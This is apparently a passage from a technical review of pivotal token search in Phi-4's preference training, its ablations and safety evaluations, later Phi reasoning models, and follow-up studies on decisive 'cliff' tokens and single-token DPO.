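| Length of each output | One token | A whole response |
| Who decides which is better | An oracle with the correct answer | GPT-4o |
| Where the outputs come from | Rollouts | GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 |
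| Questions | Checkable, and neither too easy nor too hard | General instructions |
| Pairs | About 250,000 | About 842,000 |

Any of these differences could explain why the PTS round did better on MATH. The improvement may come simply from training on mathematics problems of the right difficulty with reliable labels. Some of the gain on GPQA and MMLU-Pro may also come from practice with the format, since both are multiple-choice tests and most of the PTS pairs came from multiple-choice questions. MATH is not multiple-choice, which is another reason to give it more weight.

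A better control would be ordinary DPO on the same questions with the same oracle, pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones. Abdin and colleagues never run this comparison, though it would have taken little extra work because the search already generates rollouts and checks their answers. If PTS beat this control, the single-token format would explain the difference, and if it didn't, a much simpler method would be enough.

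Later work on other token-level methods does include such a control. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes a form of DPO that scores the risk of each token, and its ablation includes ordinary DPO as a baseline. The full method improved accuracy by 8.3% on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, and by the same amount on a safety dataset. Removing the token scores alone made the results consistently worse. This makes it more likely that token-level training can help, but the method trains on whole responses and reweights their tokens, so its results are of little use for estimating the size of the effect in Phi-4.

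A separate problem with ArenaHard is that a GPT-4 model does the scoring. GPT-4o also chose the accepted responses in the judge-guided round, so some of that round's 13.1-point gain may come from learning to write responses that GPT-4 models score highly. Abdin and colleagues warn that such judges can favour style and fluency over accuracy. Learning to suit the judge is a less likely explanation for the 9.8-point gain from PTS alone, because an oracle picked nearly all of its accepted tokens.

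PhiBench is not independent evidence either. Its questions are original, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training, but the team used the benchmark to choose data mixtures and training settings. The November 2024 competition was a cleaner test because its questions came out after the team had collected all its training data. The last three candidate models all averaged more than 89 points out of 150. There is no published score for a version without PTS, so the results are evidence of Phi-4's mathematical ability but don't show how much PTS contributed to it.

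### Safety

Both DPO rounds also contained pairs on safety and unknown answers, about 1% of the PTS round and 5% of the judge-guided round. The safety data came from public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness and from examples that Microsoft generated for its own categories of harm. The ablation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of single-token pairs, even within the PTS round. For example, the drop in SimpleQA scores after that round probably comes from the 3,000 pairs on safety and unknown answers rather than from pivotal tokens.

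To test safety, Abdin and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate conversations with the model and grade its responses. GPT-4o graded grounding, or whether a response sticks to the information in the prompt, from 0 to 5, where higher is better. For the other tests, it graded the severity of harm from 0 to 7, and the result is the share of responses at or above a cutoff, so lower is better. The cutoff was 3 for continuing or summarising harmful content and 1 for the rest.

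| Test | Phi-3 14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding (higher is better) | 4.787 | 4.619 |
| Reproducing books, news, recipes or songs | 0.251 | 0.121 |
| Continuing harmful content | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| Summarising harmful content | 0.112 | 0.102 |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to get around safety training) | 0.111 | 0.073 |

Phi-4 was clearly better than its predecessor, Phi-3, at resisting jailbreaks and at avoiding reproducing other people's work. It was slightly worse on grounding, and it continued harmful content more than three times as often as Phi-3, the highest rate of the eight models compared. Abdin and colleagues don't comment on this result. They again used GPT-4o both as a source of training preferences and as the grader, and they give no sample sizes, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent two weeks looking for risky behaviour and found Phi-4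 broadly similar to the Phi-3 models.

Phi-3 and Phi-4 also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison can't show what post-training did for safety. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) offers a closer comparison between two models fine-tuned on the same kind of reasoning data, one built on the finished Phi-4 and the other on the checkpoint from before post-training. The model built on the finished Phi-4 was slightly safer, which the report attributes to Phi-4's safety-focused post-training as a whole. The ablation included no safety tests, so the effect of PTS on safety remains unmeasured.

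## What later Phi models kept, and later studies of pivotal tokens

Microsoft published several more Phi-4 models between early 2025 and March 2026. Some started from the original Phi-4's finished weights, which PTS had already changed, so they could benefit from the method without their developers running it again. None of the technical reports describes a new round of PTS, though developers don't always publish every training step.

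### Phi-4-mini and Rollout DPO

Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, came out in early 2025. According to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), its pretraining set of 5 trillion tokens included Phi-4's synthetic data. The model did not inherit Phi-4's weights. Its post-training put more emphasis on following instructions, which had been a weakness of Phi-4, and on summarising, completing code and calling outside software.

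The team also trained an experimental reasoning version of Phi-4-mini, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They trained it on about 60 billion tokens of reasoning by larger models, then on about 200,000 selected examples. The last stage was Rollout DPO, which used 300,000 pairs of whole responses, with the correct response in each pair accepted and the incorrect one rejected. The team kept this data out of the released Phi-4-mini.

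*Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a four-stage recipe for a model released in April 2025. The team gathered about 10 million responses to 1.6 million questions, some from public datasets and others from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. A program checked the answers to mathematics questions, and GPT-4o-mini rechecked those marked wrong. The first stage trained Phi-4-mini on the correct responses, and the second on a smaller and harder selection of them. The third, Rollout DPO, paired correct responses with the wrong ones that the first two stages had discarded. The fourth was reinforcement learning.

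| Model after each stage | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| + training on all correct responses | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| + training on the harder selection | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| + Rollout DPO | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| + reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the 6.7-point gain from Rollout DPO equals two questions. Even with scores averaged over three runs, the standard error of the difference is probably at least five points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The 4.3-point gain on MATH-500 is more than three standard errors. The GPQA score hardly changed.

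Rollout DPO resembles the control that Phi-4's ablation lacked, because it uses ordinary DPO on whole responses with checked answers. Nobody tried both Rollout DPO and PTS on the same model, so it's unclear whether PTS would have done better. Some of the gain may also be distillation, since the accepted responses came largely from a stronger model. But the MATH-500 result shows that DPO can improve a model's mathematics despite the noise in whole-response pairs that worried Phi-4's designers.

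The fourth stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, and each gets a reward, here +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each reward *R* with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct response has an advantage *A* of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can change. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so GRPO also rewards the harmful tokens in a correct solution. Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, GRPO keeps sampling new responses from the model as the model changes.

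If all eight responses to a question are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled extra responses to hard questions, kept equal numbers of correct and wrong ones, and dropped questions that the model answered correctly too often.

### Phi-4-reasoning and its two starting points

Phi-4-reasoning, also from April 2025, is more closely connected to PTS because it started from the finished Phi-4. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* describes supervised fine-tuning on 1.4 million responses by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The training ran through 16 billion tokens, about twice as many as Phi-4's own SFT, at ten times the learning rate.

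A second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, received 90 further steps of GRPO training, each on 64 mathematics problems with eight responses per problem. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, but also on the response's length. A correct answer earned the full accuracy reward unless the response exceeded 25,600 tokens, while a wrong answer lost less if the response was longer. The AIME 2024 score rose by more than ten points, but this somewhat overstates the improvement because the team chose the checkpoint that scored best on that test.

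In early experiments, the team tried both the finished Phi-4 and the checkpoint from before its post-training as starting points. The two led to similar scores on reasoning benchmarks, so the team chose the finished Phi-4 for its slight advantage in safety.

The model built on the finished Phi-4 apparently didn't score higher, so the reasoning gains from PTS seem to have been largely redundant once the model had learned from o3-mini. This is plausible because PTS alone had added 3.4 points on MATH, whereas the new training added more than 50 points to Phi-4's scores on both AIME 2025 and OmniMath, another set of competition problems.

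The comparison is weak evidence, though. The report gives no scores for it, and the early experiments were short runs on limited data. The team tracked progress with AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, two small tests on which "similar" scores could differ by several points. The report says AIME scores can differ by 5 to 10 points between evaluations, even when each is an average of five runs. The comparison removes SFT and both DPO rounds together, so it can't isolate the effect of PTS. It also doesn't show how much PTS helped the released Phi-4, which most users ran without any further training.

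The team's method of choosing training problems resembles PTS. They looked for "teachable" prompts at the edge of Phi-4's ability. When a question had no verified answer, they used a strong model's most common answer instead and measured how often a weaker model, such as Phi-4 or GPT-4o, agreed with it. They kept questions with a meaningful gap between the two models. PTS also selected questions by estimated success rate, but its purpose was to find pivotal tokens, so it could not use questions that the model always fails. Fine-tuning on o3-mini's solutions can use those questions too. In the report, the team does not trace its selection method to PTS, and both methods may simply reflect the common view that models learn most from problems of moderate difficulty.

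### The latest Phi models

Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, released in March 2026, also builds on Phi-4's weights. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, attached an image encoder to Phi-4-reasoning and trained the combination in three stages. The first stage trained only the small network that connects the two parts. The second trained the whole model on about 190 billion tokens of images and text, and the third added long documents, multiple images and safety data. They used neither DPO nor reinforcement learning. Any effect of PTS on this model would have had to persist through both the o3-mini training and these three stages.

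Microsoft also released Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, a faster successor to Phi-4-mini. Microsoft's *Reasoning reimagined* attributes up to ten times the throughput to the model's hybrid architecture. The vision model seems to be the newest Phi model, and Microsoft has begun to replace Phi in its own products. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) describes a plan to move Windows from Phi Silica, its built-in language model, to Aion Instruct. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Edge browser has already replaced Phi-4-mini with Aion Instruct.

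The compute needed for pivotal token search is one possible reason the reasoning models used other methods, although the reports don't give this reason. In the Phi-4-mini-reasoning project, correct responses to a single prompt ranged from about 12,000 to 20,000 tokens. With 64 rollouts per estimate, searching a 300-token solution takes roughly 100,000 generated tokens. A 12,000-token response would need about 15 estimates, with rollouts averaging 6,000 tokens. That comes to nearly 6 million tokens, about 60 times as many, for what may be a single preference pair.

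### Cliff tokens

Asankhaya Sharma has published an open-source tool for PTS, which lets developers outside Microsoft run the search on other models. Researchers have also examined decisive tokens without using Phi-4's search. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, studied tokens that sharply lower p(success). They ran 64 rollouts after every token instead of dividing the response, and they adjusted the threshold for sampling noise. A token counts as a cliff if

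$$\text{drop in } p(\text{success}) > 0.1 + 1.645 \times \text{standard error of the drop}$$

A fall from 1.00 to 0.80 qualifies because the threshold there is 0.18, but an equal fall from 0.50 to 0.30 does not, because estimates near the middle are noisier and the threshold rises to 0.24. A fixed threshold of 0.2, as in Phi-4's GPT-4o illustration, would accept both.

The study covered seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and 230 mathematics problems. It found 709 cliffs in 1,610 responses and used about 4,000 GPU-hours. To test whether the cliffs mattered, Ko and colleagues took incorrect responses and generated new endings from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, single attempts succeeded 60% of the time when they started before the cliff and 23% when they started after it. With 64 attempts from before the cliff,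 at least one always succeeded.

The second result is less impressive than it looks because a token counts as a cliff only if the estimated p(success) before it was at least 0.18, and at that rate 64 attempts would almost never all fail. The first result is more informative because the new endings were independent of the rollouts that had identified the cliff, so noise alone couldn't reproduce the gap. The gap was much smaller for some models. For Qwen3-4B on the same problems, the figures were 38% and 36%, though with only four responses.

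Many of the cliffs are probably not real. Ko and colleagues call a cliff deterministic if the model was nearly certain to write the token. Deterministic cliffs made up 9% to 48% of the total, depending on the model, and Ko and colleagues interpret these cliffs as errors to which the model is firmly committed. But a token with a probability above 0.99 can't lower p(success) by more than 0.01, so a measured drop of 0.18 or more must come from sampling noise or a flaw in the measurement. Noise is a likely cause. At a p(success) of 0.5, a token with no effect would cross the threshold only about 0.3% of the time, but the study applied the test to every token in hundreds of long responses.

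PTS can miss a pivotal token if a later token cancels its effect, and the same experiment is relevant to this weakness. Ko and colleagues checked how many cliffs they would have found by comparing p(success) only at the ends of short segments. They would have found 41% with segments of four tokens and 34% with segments of 32. PTS would probably miss many cliffs for the same reason. Missing some of them would be harmless because they were only sampling noise, but others would be real cliffs. In one response by Qwen3-4B, p(success) fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected itself. About a third of the responses with a cliff still reached the right answer.

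### How much the choice of token matters

A cliff shows what happened after the token the model wrote, but not what would have happened after the alternatives. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*. For their main dataset, they took 500 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. In each solution, they picked a point where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token. They ran 128 rollouts from every candidate token with a probability of at least 1%.

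The best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14.1 points at only a tenth of the positions. These figures are inflated, because picking the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates exaggerates the gap. If five candidates all had a true success rate of 50%, noise alone would produce a gap of about ten points. Most uncertain tokens in this model's long solutions seem to matter little, which fits the premise of PTS that only a few tokens are decisive. The result also suggests that decisive tokens may be rare in reasoning models, which have more chances to recover.

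Yang and colleagues then tested whether the model's internal activations could predict which candidate is better. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a candidate's relative success rate from a few activation values. When two candidates' measured success rates differed by at least eight points, the best probe ranked the better one higher about 59% of the time, compared with 51% for the model's own token probabilities and 50% for guessing. The probability a model assigns to a token therefore poorly predicts whether the token will help, at least at uncertain positions, which is a good reason for PTS to measure success with rollouts.

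When the probe chose the token at up to 64 uncertain points per solution, accuracy on 100 new problems rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, a gain of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3). Choosing at random among the plausible candidates raised accuracy to 51.8%, so the probe's contribution may be smaller than the full gain. The experiment supports the idea that some token choices are consequential, but it doesn't test single-token training because the model's weights never changed.

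### A direct test of single-token training

Ko and colleagues did run such a test. They searched for cliffs in three models' solutions to the GSM8K training problems, then ran 64 rollouts from each of the ten most likely tokens at every cliff. Each preference pair had the cliff token as the rejected response and a safer token as the accepted one. They call DPO on these pairs Cliff-DPO, which uses the same one-token loss as Phi-4's PTS round.

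They compared it with ordinary DPO on whole correct and incorrect solutions to the same training problems, the control missing from Phi-4's ablation. They also compared it with Lin and colleagues' token-weighted DPO. The table shows accuracy in percent, with Cliff-DPO trained on all types of cliff.

| Model | Test | Before training | Whole-response DPO | Lin and colleagues' method | Cliff-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
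| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 84.5 |
| | GSM1K | 78.2 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 79.8 |
| | MATH-500 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 39.3 | 40.8 | 45.1 | 45.6 |
| | GSM1K | 36.0 | 35.7 | 41.4 | 39.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 61.5 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| | GSM1K | 57.0 | 56.6 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 54.0 | 54.5 |

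Cliff-DPO beat whole-response DPO in all nine comparisons, by 2.6 points on average, while applying its loss to 1% to 3% as many tokens. This is the best available evidence that single-token pairs can outperform whole-response pairs. AIME 2025 was too hard for these models, and every score was below 5%.

The comparison was not entirely even. Whole-response DPO had one pair per problem, 4,000 to 6,800 in total, while Cliff-DPO had roughly 19,000 to 33,000. Cliff-DPO also needed far more rollouts to build its dataset, and the same computing power could have produced many more whole-response pairs. The two smaller models used a higher learning rate for Cliff-DPO, although Ko and colleagues found that whole-response DPO did worse with Cliff-DPO's settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, where both methods used the same learning rate, Cliff-DPO led by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

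The deterministic cliffs serve as an unplanned control. Those tokens can't have caused the measured drops, so training against them should not help. It still raised GSM8K scores by 2.2 points in both smaller models, but not in Llama-3.1-8B. With equal amounts of training data, training on the other kinds of cliff scored higher than this control on all three tests for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B, but by no more than 1.3 points. For Llama-3.2-1B, the control scored higher on two of the three tests. Some of Cliff-DPO's gain may therefore come from side effects of the training, such as changes in how the model lays out its answers.

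Lin and colleagues' method did about as well as Cliff-DPO overall, without running rollouts from every token. For every model, it did better on GSM1K and worse on MATH-500. The results support concentrating training on decisive tokens, but they don't show a clear advantage for one-token pairs over a method that needs less compute.
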